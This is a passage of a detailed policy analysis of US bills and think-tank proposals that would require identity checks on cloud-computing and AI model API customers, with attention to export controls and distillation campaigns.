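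SB 1047 would have applied to American and foreign customers alike, unlike any of the federal customer checks in the table. It would also have required operators to ask about a customer's purpose, which the proposed cloud rule would not. Operators could have managed this because so few customers buy computing on that scale, but an API provider with millions of accounts could not question each customer this way.

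A cluster operator that broke these rules would have risked a civil fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky ways, rather than to the customer clause. SB 53, the frontier AI law California adopted a year later, has no equivalent clause.

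### Controls on exports and remote access

Two other bills would have relied on export controls, which can require a company to get a licence before supplying certain foreigners. Neither bill includes a customer identification program, but a company would find it hard to comply without knowing who its customers are.

Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act in May 2024. It would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems that threatened national security, and to restrict related activities by US persons. A developer sending such a system's weights to a foreign company might have needed a licence, which would have required it to identify the recipient and the intended use.

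An API customer, however, does not receive the weights. A developer could have argued that answering API requests was not an export, since the Bureau of Industry and Security did not then treat renting out computing power as one. The ENFORCE Act would therefore have most clearly affected developers that sent models abroad, and would have had much less effect on those that kept them on their own servers. McCaul's committee approved the bill the same month, but the full House never voted on it.

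The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cases in which a foreigner uses a controlled item over a network. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, got a similar bill through the House in 2024, but it died in the Senate, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the current version in January 2026.

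The House and Senate versions differ in ways that matter for model APIs. The House version defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from a different location than the item. This definition comes from a summary by Congress's researchers, reproduced on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The Commerce Department could impose controls only after determining that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

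Supporters of the bill mostly talk about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, gives advanced AI chips as its example of technology that foreign adversaries can now reach through the cloud. But export law can also cover software and technology, and the abandoned Biden-era rule on AI exports would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. If Commerce adopted such a control, the House definition of remote access might be broad enough to cover a foreign customer's API requests. A developer would probably reply that the customer has access only to the model's answers, not its weights, and the House text does not settle the question.

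The Senate version would probably rule it out. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the bill covers only remote access through IaaS from outside the United States by "foreign persons of concern", meaning governments, companies and people from China and certain other countries. The Lisbon founder is a foreign person under the House version, but she would be a foreign person of concern under the Senate version only if she had ties to one of those countries.

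Either version would punish a company for supplying a prohibited customer without telling it how to verify its customers' identities. Wise expects companies to need better customer verification and records of individual transactions to comply. The banking rule is more lenient, because a bank that has formed a reasonable belief about a customer's identity has complied even if the customer turns out to be an impostor. Export law allows civil penalties even when a company did not know it was breaking the rules, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

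The law firm Latham & Watkins noted after the House vote that the bill was pending before the Senate Banking Committee, and it appears to still be there. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after 2024.

### Gottheimer's draft of January 2026

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsors the text that looks most like a know-your-customer law for AI. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), is dated 11 January 2026 and leaves the bill number blank. According to its title, the rules would determine whether certain foreign entities were using American data centres "to train artificial intelligence models".

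None of the duties that follow mention AI. The definitions at the end explain that "AI" means artificial intelligence, but the abbreviation appears only in the section heading. The Commerce Secretary would have to make US providers of IaaS do two things:

- verify the identity of their foreign customers
- give "such a verification" to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) if "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" was using their product.

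The first duty covers every foreign customer, whatever they use the computing for. A provider would have to verify the Lisbon company even if it rented only one small server to host its website. The draft would not require anyone to find out whether a customer was training a model, so it would not produce the information its title refers to.

The title of Gottheimer's draft may come from descriptions of the proposed cloud rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) summarised that rule as requiring cloud companies to find out "whether foreign entities are accessing U.S. data centers" for AI training. The draft's title uses almost the same words, with "specified" added. But the draft, unlike the 2024 proposal, has no section on reporting AI training.

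The second duty depends on the term "specified foreign entity", which the draft takes from the tax code. Congress wrote that definition in 2025 to keep clean-energy tax credits away from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It covers companies on several government lists, such as the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. It also covers any "foreign-controlled entity", which includes citizens of the four countries who are not US citizens or permanent residents.

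This definition has odd results when applied to cloud accounts. An Iranian doctoral student in Lisbon who rents a small American server for her thesis fits it, so the provider would have to send her verified identity to American intelligence agencies, even if nobody suspected her of anything. The duty also covers customers "associated with" a specified foreign entity, a phrase the draft does not define. A six-person software company might be covered because one of its founders is a Chinese citizen.

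A Chinese AI company could go undetected under the draft by renting servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary would fit the definition because a Chinese company controls it. But the draft does not mention beneficial owners, so a provider could confirm that the subsidiary's Singapore registration is genuine without learning who controls it. The proposed cloud rule and the Senate bill of 2024 both required information on beneficial ownership.

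The draft also provides for bans on customers. The provision's heading refers to "prohibitions on accounts with certain foreign jurisdictions", but its text allows bans only on individual customers. If the Secretary, working with the intelligence agencies and CISA, determined that a customer from a specified foreign entity was using an American cloud for malicious cyber activities, the Secretary would have to ban that customer. Under Trump's 2021 order, by comparison, the Secretary may choose whether to act, and may target a whole country. Training a powerful AI model is not in itself a malicious cyber activity, so a Chinese laboratory could openly do this on American servers without triggering the ban.

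The draft omits much of what a provider would need to know. It has no rule on how long to keep records, no penalty and no provision for resellers. It does not define a foreign customer, and it defines "U.S. IaaS providers" as American IaaS providers of American IaaS products. It assigns the work to an "Under Secretary for Industry and Commerce", although the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security is the Under Secretary for Industry and Security.

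The Commerce Department would have 180 days to fill these gaps by regulation, and it could take most of the answers from its 2024 proposal. With a statute, the identity checks would also no longer depend on a national emergency. But without a penalty in the statute, Commerce would probably still need its emergency powers to punish a provider that ignored the rules.

For five years, the Secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on how customers used IaaS products, what percentage of them were specified foreign entities, and what percentage of those entities had malicious intent. To calculate the first percentage, Commerce would need to know how many customers each provider had, including Americans. The draft does not explicitly require providers to supply that number or to describe what their customers do. Commerce and CISA would also study whether some form of advance screening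 could keep out specified foreign entities with malicious intent.

### From a duty to a permission

In late June 2026, Rep. Josh Gottheimer and Rep. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which they described in incompatible ways. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office, says the bill would let cloud providers "voluntarily report" suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. In the same press release and in the committee's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says it will "require" providers to protect their products "by simply verifying the identity of their users".

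News coverage added to the confusion. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* reported that the bill had no title or number yet and would require know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. The article's wording matches the January draft.

The official record supports Gottheimer's account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026, H.R. 9546) has a formal title about "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government" concerning specified foreign entities. The bill refers to the sections of federal law that restrict what communications and cloud companies may disclose about their customers. An exception to those restrictions would allow companies to notify the government but not require them to. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, which handles those privacy laws, and no later action is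 apparent.

The Cloud Security Act seems to have dropped the verification duty. Gottheimer's office argues that companies now take a legal risk if they report a suspicious customer, because the law generally prohibits them from giving customer records to the government. The January draft did not mention that prohibition, so a provider that sent verified identities to intelligence agencies might have had to defend itself in court. The June bill deals with the legal risk, but a provider that has only an email address and a card number can report suspicious activity and still may have little idea whether the customer has any connection with an adversary.

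### The general AI bills of 2026

The bills that would bind frontier developers grew out of state laws on model safety and share their concerns. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a summary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists no duty to identify customers among the draft's requirements. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days, and protect employees who report violations. The largest would also have to pay licensed outside organisations to assess them. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

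For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how companies distribute and offer AI systems and how people use them. The draft would not itself require customer checks, but it would probably let California or New York require them, because such a law would concern the sale of access to a finished model.

Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which followed in July, would require large developers to publish a safety framework. These are companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years, and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The framework would have to explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, assesses and reduces the risks, protects model weights from theft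 and responds to incidents. Its required contents do not include customer identity. The Act's registry would identify developers, not the people who use their models.

The Act's definition of a critical safety incident would also exclude the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways. The campaigns collected the model's answers through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, without access to its weights. If the Act had been law in February, it would not have required Anthropic to report the accounts.

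The FRONTIER Act could still lead to identity checks indirectly, though the Act itself would not require them. A large developer would have to comply with the framework it published and hire an independent auditor every year to confirm that it had. If the framework listed ID checks as a safeguard against biological weapons, the developer could no longer drop them without explanation, as a provider can today, because it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to the framework. The framework must also explain how the developer takes account of widely accepted industry practices, so checks could spread if they became common. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a determined official might try to include customer checks among them.

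A House bill of 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, put forward a package of proposals in July, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyses two of them. His Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would create a public registry of frontier models and make providers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. His data-centre bill, S. 5054, would make operators disclose their water and electricity use, but the firm's list of disclosures does not include the customers who rent the machines. King & Spalding thought the bills unlikely to pass in this Congress.

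Anthropic's draft bill does not seem to include customer checks either. Baker Botts explains that the bill's duties follow the company's June 2026 policy framework, which would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson listed the bill's requirements for developers as testing, openness about the results, independent evaluation and security.

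Anthropic, somewhat surprisingly, left out customer checks, even though it had published the most detailed description of fraudulent accounts at any AI company. Requiring all large developers to check customers would have stopped competitors from winning customers by checking them less strictly. It would also have turned Anthropic's own decisions about whom to check into legal obligations, which may be reason enough to leave the requirement out.

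Of the proposals, H.R. 8283 deals most directly with API access. According to LegisLetter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, it would protect closed models that customers reach through an API or app, but it would do so by naming and punishing foreign companies that copy them.

None of these general proposals has become law. After the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported that the bipartisan bills on audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns had not become law either.

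### Age checks on chatbot users

The GUARD Act (S. 3062 in the Senate, H.R. 8623 in the House) is the bill most likely to make an AI company ask an American for identification. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025, and a Senate committee approved it in May 2026, but it has not become law. As introduced, it would require companies that offer chatbots to the public to check every user's age, for example with a government ID, and to keep minors away from chatbots designed to act as companions. Because the bill aims to protect children, an outside service could confirm that a user is an adult without passing on the name, and the company would not have to report the user to anyone. A customer check for security would need the name. It would also have to cover businesses that connect their own software to a model, and a law about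 chatbots might not apply to them.

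## What have policy institutes and companies proposed?

Most policy papers that call for a legal duty to check customers would place it on companies that rent out computing power. Authors who worry about what customers do with finished models have mostly asked for voluntary standards, shared warnings and penalties for abusers. None of the proposals discussed below would have Congress require every frontier developer to verify all its API customers, though Microsoft's, one of the earliest, came closest.

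### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) came out in May of that year, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the foreword, the company's president, Brad Smith, proposed a legal framework for AI that would borrow the know-your-customer principle from banking. He called his version "KY3C" because it covered three things:

- Developers of designated powerful models would have to know the cloud on which their models were developed and run.
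- In some situations, such as "sensitive uses", the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was.
- Labels would let the public know when AI had produced a video or audio file.

The duty to know customers could fall on a model developer, an application provider or a cloud operator, depending on which one dealt directly with the customer. If the Lisbon bookkeeping company bought access from a developer, the developer would check it. If it bought the same model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would. The cafés deal only with the bookkeeping company, so that six-person firm would have to check them if reading receipts counted as a sensitive use, which is unlikely. This arrangement would avoid duplicate checks, but it relies on every company in the chain to check its own customers, and a proxy service that makes its money by hiding customers would not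 do so.

In his foreword, Smith gave no figure for how powerful a model had to be, and did not define sensitive uses or list the data that companies would collect. He also did not say whether AI companies would have to report suspicious customers, as banks must.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the design. It also wanted the government to license highly capable models, and a company of its size can more easily absorb the cost of licences and identity checks than a new competitor can. But the blueprint would also have placed duties on Microsoft as a cloud operator and as a seller of AI applications.

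### Checks on the largest renters of computing power

Later in 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies check any customer that rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. It defined such models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities", a definition taken from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023). That definition is hard to apply in advance because nobody can reliably predict which dangerous capabilities a new model will have. Computing power gives an earlier signal, since models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

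Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which only a handful of models would have reached at the time. They argued that customers above the threshold could afford the paperwork, citing an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train. The government would regularly review the threshold with the industry. It might have to lower the threshold as developers learned to train good models with less computing, or could raise it if society became better at coping with powerful AI.

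A cloud company could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data, because it bills customers for the hours they rent each chip and can convert those hours into operations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and loss of access at 100 per cent for customers that had not passed the checks. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most use either far less computing than a frontier developer or at least as much.

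The checks themselves would be much more thorough than those in the proposed cloud rule of January 2024. A cloud company might have to collect:

- the customer's name, legal form, registered address, proof of incorporation, articles of association and tax number
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of its key personnel and every beneficial owner
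- the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone who would sublet it.

The company would check this information against government registries and keep records of the customers it accepted and refused. Egan and Heim's scheme would ask for a great deal of information from a few customers, whether or not they were foreign. The 2024 proposal would ask for less, but from every foreign customer, even one renting a single server. Egan and Heim thought both approaches could be used, with light checks on cloud customers under Trump's 2021 order and full checks above the threshold.

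Cloud companies would have to report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Possible warning signs included being on the Entity List (Commerce's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence), having unclear sources of funding, and moving large amounts of data to or from a country of concern.

Innocent customers could match some of the other signs. One was a director who currently held a post at a research institution from a country of concern, which could describe a start-up founded by academics. Another was a request for much more computing power than existing leading models had needed, which every leading developer would make when it began its next big model. Egan and Heim probably would not have seen this as a flaw, since they wanted the scheme to warn officials of sudden advances in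 AI as well as to catch adversaries.

They preferred these checks to a ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own alternatives. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while the United States cannot recall a chip it has exported. They would have required an export licence only for supplying computing above the threshold to companies on the Entity List.

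Egan and Heim acknowledged several gaps. A customer could split a project among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, much as some bank customers split up cash deposits to avoid being reported. Cloud companies would struggle to verify what customers said they were doing. The threshold would also miss smaller, specialised models that could help someone develop chemical weapons.

They also left out inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and mentioned oversight of large-scale inference only as a possible future tool. Their scheme would therefore have identified the company training a frontier model but none of the customers who later used it through an API.

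### What a cloud company can find out

Heim, Fist, Egan and five colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could help regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, checking customers' activities and cutting off those who broke the rules. They compared this role to that of airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. To close a gap in Biden's 2023 order, which covered only foreign customers, they also proposed that cloud companies identify American customers that used frontier-scale computing.

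Heim and colleagues judged identity checks feasible for large cloud customers, but with "several strong caveats". Cloud companies already hold names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, but customers can falsify much of this. A well-funded group trying to hide might get through an ordinary check. For such cases, Heim and colleagues pointed to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. Cloud companies could manage this because very few customers rent computing on such a large scale. Because privacy laws differ between countries, they recommended standardising the requirements internationally.

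Heim and colleagues asked whether a cloud company could tell what a customer was doing without reading its data. In one test, software was 95 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten types of AI model was running, using only technical measurements from the machines. They warned that the test conditions were tidier than those in a real data centre, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high. If a cloud company classified 1,000 large projects a year with that accuracy, it would get about 50 wrong, and some of those mistakes could lead to false reports to a regulator.

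Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer access to ready-made models, such as ordinary model APIs. They noted in passing that their methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too.

### Computing checks after 2024

Researchers kept proposing checks on computing after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to verify cloud customers who use more than a set amount of computing, check them against international watchlists, and log their usage. Customers would also declare the purpose of their projects, and the companies would have to refuse large amounts of computing to unverified customers. The main aim is to let governments pause AI development by allowing only approved customers enough computing to train a frontier system.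 That would require licensing as well as identity checks, and it would work only if other countries with large data centres joined.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) focuses on whether a customer's use of computing fits its business. Customers would declare their line of business, their planned work and the regions where it would run, and acknowledge a list of prohibited uses. The provider would check the declarations against business registers, annual reports and financial statements, then file a form with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirming that the declarations matched these records.

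The paper's example of a warning sign is a biology laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing. This could prompt useful questions, but it proves little, because a laboratory may have good reason to train a large protein model. A business register can show that a company works in biology, but not what it runs on its rented chips. A military front company could also choose a line of business that fits its declared use.

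### Proposals to stop distillation

In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, customers bought answers from AI models rather than renting large amounts of American computing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed set of recommendations in response. It covers customer checks in three ways, none of which is a general duty to verify API customers.

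Remler and Hayum make only one suggestion for ordinary customers, and it is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works with AI companies, would write best practices for smaller developers, which could include guidance on verifying business customers.

The second recommendation is that BIS add foreign intermediaries to the Entity List if they pass customers' requests on to American models and are involved in distillation. This would include any that had served as conduits and lacked adequate know-your-customer controls. American companies that host models would receive standing guidance to look more closely at any new intermediary that shared staff, payment channels or infrastructure with a listed one.

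The third proposal would be binding. CNAS noted in June that BIS did not treat answering API requests as supplying a controlled item, so adding a company to the Entity List might not stop American companies from serving it. CNAS therefore asked the president to declare a national emergency over distillation and prohibit American cloud and model providers from serving named foreign entities. The order would not require a customer identification program, but to comply safely, a provider would have to find out whether a customer was a named company or was acting for one. The ban could therefore lead to more identity checks than the voluntary guidance.

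CNAS also wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which it described as giving BIS authority over access to controlled items through model APIs. The bill's text, especially in the Senate version, is less clear on this point than CNAS's description.

Remler and Hayum give fairly strong reasons for preferring other measures. The big developers already screen new accounts and have a strong incentive to stop competitors from copying their models, but the copying campaigns got past that screening with purchased credentials. Each developer also sees only its own traffic, so a campaign spread across several providers can look small to each of them.

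CNAS therefore put more weight on sharing information. It proposed that AI developers, cloud companies and American routing services set up a forum to exchange warning signs, such as details of suspicious accounts and digital fingerprints of prompts, while leaving out personal information about legitimate users. Companies already share some of this, but their lawyers worry about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can disclose about customers. CNAS asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify that such sharing is lawful.

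The argument from incentives is weaker for cloud platforms and routing services. CNAS itself observed that cloud companies profit from offering everyone's models, whichever developer is ahead, and that routing services earn more when they process more requests. CNAS did not propose a legal duty for these companies, though one would change their behaviour more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The report's estimates of the damage also need some care. It cites a calculation by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. CNAS argued that, even divided among the three Chinese firms, this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used in one stage of training its R1 model. An equal division gives each firm 50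 to 133 billion tokens, which is roughly 8 to 21 times as many, or about one order of magnitude.

DeepSeek accounted for only 1 per cent of the exchanges. If those were of average length, they came to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than that stage of R1's training had used. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges. CNAS acknowledged that measuring the benefit directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

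IAPS asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to explore a framework of minimum defences against distillation, including access controls, monitoring and attack response. The framework would mainly help smaller model providers, cloud platforms and resellers that lack the expertise to defend themselves. IAPS did not define the access controls, so they might or might not include identity checks. NIST writes standards but does not enforce them, so the framework would be binding only if a law or contract required it.

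In her Senate testimony, Toner did not recommend identity checks on customers. Like CNAS, she wanted the government to share intelligence with AI companies and clarify antitrust law. She warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for instance by restricting how American companies offer their products. She did call for careful vetting of AI companies' employees, who might steal model weights or trade secrets.

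### Verified access to dangerous capabilities

Researchers concerned with cyberattacks and biological weapons have proposed checking only the customers who want more than ordinary access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three levels of access to AI's hacking abilities. The makers of major operating systems and security products would get a model that has minimal safeguards and could automate even clearly malicious operations. Other trusted organisations would get partial access with reduced safeguards, and everyone else would get the normal safeguards.

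Besides proving its identity, an organisation at the top level would need the technical ability to use the tools and security good enough to keep attackers from stealing its access. Its products would also have to be important enough that a successful attack on them would do wide damage. The scheme would reassess organisations over time and could admit more as they fixed existing weaknesses.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, makes a similar recommendation. Developers would remove the most restricted material from training data, and models would refuse to discuss it with almost anyone. Verified scientists could get answers about a less restricted category if their institutions oversaw their work, and a third category would be open to everyone. Questions about especially dangerous pathogens and toxins could stay off limits even to verified researchers.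 According to the paper, other fields already verify people through their institutions, but nobody has done so systematically for AI and biological security.

Developers could adopt either scheme without a new law, and most customers would notice little change. The Lisbon founder could keep using a model to read receipts without showing her passport. But both schemes depend on the safeguards at the ordinary level, because a customer who can get around the model's refusals can get a dangerous answer without passing a check. Independent researchers might also find it hard to pass the check without the backing of a university or large company.

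These schemes would do little against distillation. IAPS notes that the campaigns targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools, which developers sell to ordinary customers. A firm that wants to copy those abilities has no reason to apply for the top level of access.

### Recent proposals for federal law

Recent proposals for federal AI law would place other duties on frontier developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that had used at least 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would publish safety frameworks that met federal standards, undergo government examination, and report quarterly to the government on how far AI was automating their research. Like the FRONTIER Act's requirements, these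 duties concern the model and the developer's precautions.

ARI's plan, like the FRONTIER Act, could still lead to customer checks indirectly. The regulator would raise the federal standards over time, drawing on what developers had already promised, and could never lower them. If the leading companies promised to verify customers who wanted help with advanced biology, that could therefore become a federal minimum.

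*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes compulsory identity checks on AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. An agent that took economically significant actions would need a registered legal identity, called an "A-corp". It would have to show its credentials when it did business, and businesses would have to check them, as banks check customers. The paper favours a law partly because some developers might not train their models to identify themselves, and users can remove such training from models they download. If the Lisbon company used an agent to order coffee machines for its clients, the seller would have to check the agent, but the underlying model's developer would not have to check the Lisbon company.

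| Proposal | Who would check | Which customers | Information collected | Who would get reports | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Developer, application provider or cloud operator | Those in situations such as sensitive uses; no figure | Not listed in the foreword | Not stated in the foreword | Yes |
| Egan and Heim | Cloud companies | Those using as much computing as GPT-4's training | Company records, owners' personal details, purpose | US government, on high-risk customers | Yes |
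| Heim and colleagues | Cloud companies | Those using computing on a frontier scale, Americans included | Identity, amount of computing, type of work | Regulators, on suspected violations | Yes |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Cloud companies | Those above a computing threshold | Identity, purpose, usage logs | Left open | Yes |
| *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* | Computing providers | Users of advanced computing | Line of business, planned work, regions | BIS | Yes |
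| CNAS | Developers and other model hosts | Business customers, suspicious intermediaries | Left to guidance | Industry forum, on signs of distillation | Only a ban on serving named entities |
| *Asymmetry by Design* | Whoever controls access to the model | Organisations wanting weaker cyber safeguards | Role, technical ability, security | None specified | Not needed |
| *BioTIER* | Whoever controls access to the model | Scientists wanting restricted biology content | Institutional affiliation | None specified | Not needed |

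### Why attention moved from computing to use

In 2023, researchers mainly wanted to know who was building dangerous models. Egan and Heim wrote that future models might make hacking and the development of biological weapons easier. By June 2026, CNAS was treating the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as an existing asset that China might copy. Once such a model is on sale, knowing who trained it does not reveal who is using it.

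Distillation also gets around a threshold based on rented computing. The buyers would not rent any chips from the provider, so a cloud company counting chip hours would see only the AI developer's own use. If a provider charged $10 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, spread over three companies and thousands of accounts. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4.

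Proposals that address model use mostly dropped the identity mandate, for practical reasons. A customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, which gives the cloud company time to investigate. API accounts open too quickly for that. Heim and colleagues could recommend intelligence reports on suspicious customers because they had a handful of very large buyers in mind. Anthropic would have needed reports on thousands of fraudulent accounts, and would first have had to identify those accounts.

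## How would the cloud rule have to change to cover a model API?

A lawmaker who wanted identity checks on model APIs would probably start with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers, which already has definitions, penalties and a list of customer data to collect. Most of the list would carry over, because the Lisbon bookkeeping company has the same name, address and owners whether it rents a server or buys a model's answers. But the proposal assumes that the customer runs its own software on someone else's computer. The lawmaker would have to rewrite the parts that depend on this, including the definitions of the covered service and the reseller, and the event that triggers a report.

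### Are hosted models already covered?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule covers only services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", which seems to leave out a plain model API. *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says the phrase suggests that the rule excludes companies selling finished software online, such as spreadsheets. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, read it the same way and asked Commerce to state the exclusion in the rule. Its suggested wording would have excluded services that let users connect to "cloud-based applications over the internet", which describes a model API fairly well.

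The draft definition arguably covers model APIs already. Commerce explains that the definition includes every service in which the customer does not control the hardware but pays a third party for access to it. This is also true of an API customer, whose requests run on the provider's chips. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), a trade group, pointed out that the draft defines neither "software" nor "predefined", and quoted a federal standard under which software includes a program's "associated data". Under that standard, a long set of instructions that makes a model behave like a tax adviser might count as the customer's own software.

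This reading is too broad, because it would also count email and online file storage as infrastructure. The draft most likely doesn't cover a plain model API. A provider that also let customers run their own programs in a workspace beside the model would be much closer to being covered.

Covering model APIs would take a new order or an act of Congress. Commerce could not do it by editing the definition, because it copied the definition from Trump's 2021 order. The new text would also need a threshold, or it would apply to every shop with a chatbot on its website. BSA suggested limiting the draft's training reports to foreign customers with access to a very large amount of computing, for example 10^26 operations. That would not work for an API, because a task like reading receipts takes very little computing however powerful the model is, so the threshold would have to be based on the model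 the customer uses.

BSA also argued that hackers gain little from finished software because it does only what its maker intended. That argument is reasonable for spreadsheets but much weaker for a frontier model, which is finished software that can write new software on request.

The draft would probably cover some API customers by accident. It applies to any account set up to provide infrastructure, and a business that buys a model through a large cloud platform normally opens a general account that also lets it rent servers. The cloud company would therefore have to identify a foreign business that wanted only the model. The draft would not require anyone to identify that business if it bought the model directly from the developer.

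### Who counts as the customer?

Under the draft, the customer is whoever signs the contract for the account. That definition would work for an API, but one contract can cover hundreds of people whom the provider never meets. The draft's rules on beneficial owners would not identify these people, because those rules apply to the owners of the company that signed, and the users of its product are usually outsiders.

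The draft excludes American providers' foreign subsidiaries, which could leave a gap. American technology companies often sign up European customers through a subsidiary in a country such as Ireland. If a model developer did this, the Lisbon company would have a contract with the Irish subsidiary. A rule with the same exclusion could then reach the Lisbon company only by treating the subsidiary as a foreign reseller of its parent's product. A lawmaker could close the gap by covering any company that sells access to a model under American control.

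### Finding the foreign customers means checking everyone

The draft limits verification to foreign customers but also makes providers look into anyone who claims to be American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers would have to verify everyone to be confident that any given customer was not foreign. BSA agreed, and added that providers would have to look for the owners of every business customer, whatever its size or industry, and read documents in many languages. Both groups represent companies that would pay for the checks, but their reasoning seems sound. Someone with a reason to hide will say he is American, so a rule that verified only self-declared foreigners would mostly check honest ones.

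In a hypothetical year, 100,000 customers open accounts with a model developer, and 40,000 of them say they are foreign. A proxy service in China registers 1,000 accounts under American names. If the developer verifies only the 40,000, it will miss all of the proxy's accounts. To find them, it would also have to check the other 60,000 customers, 59,000 of whom are who they say they are.

Technical clues are of limited use for working out where a customer is. Under the draft, foreign customers would have to say where they will use the service, but BSA objected that one customer may use a cloud service from dozens of places at once. Location is even less useful to an API provider, because requests normally come from the customer's software and carry the network address of the data centre that hosts it. A company in Shenzhen that runs its app on a server in Virginia would appear to be in Virginia.

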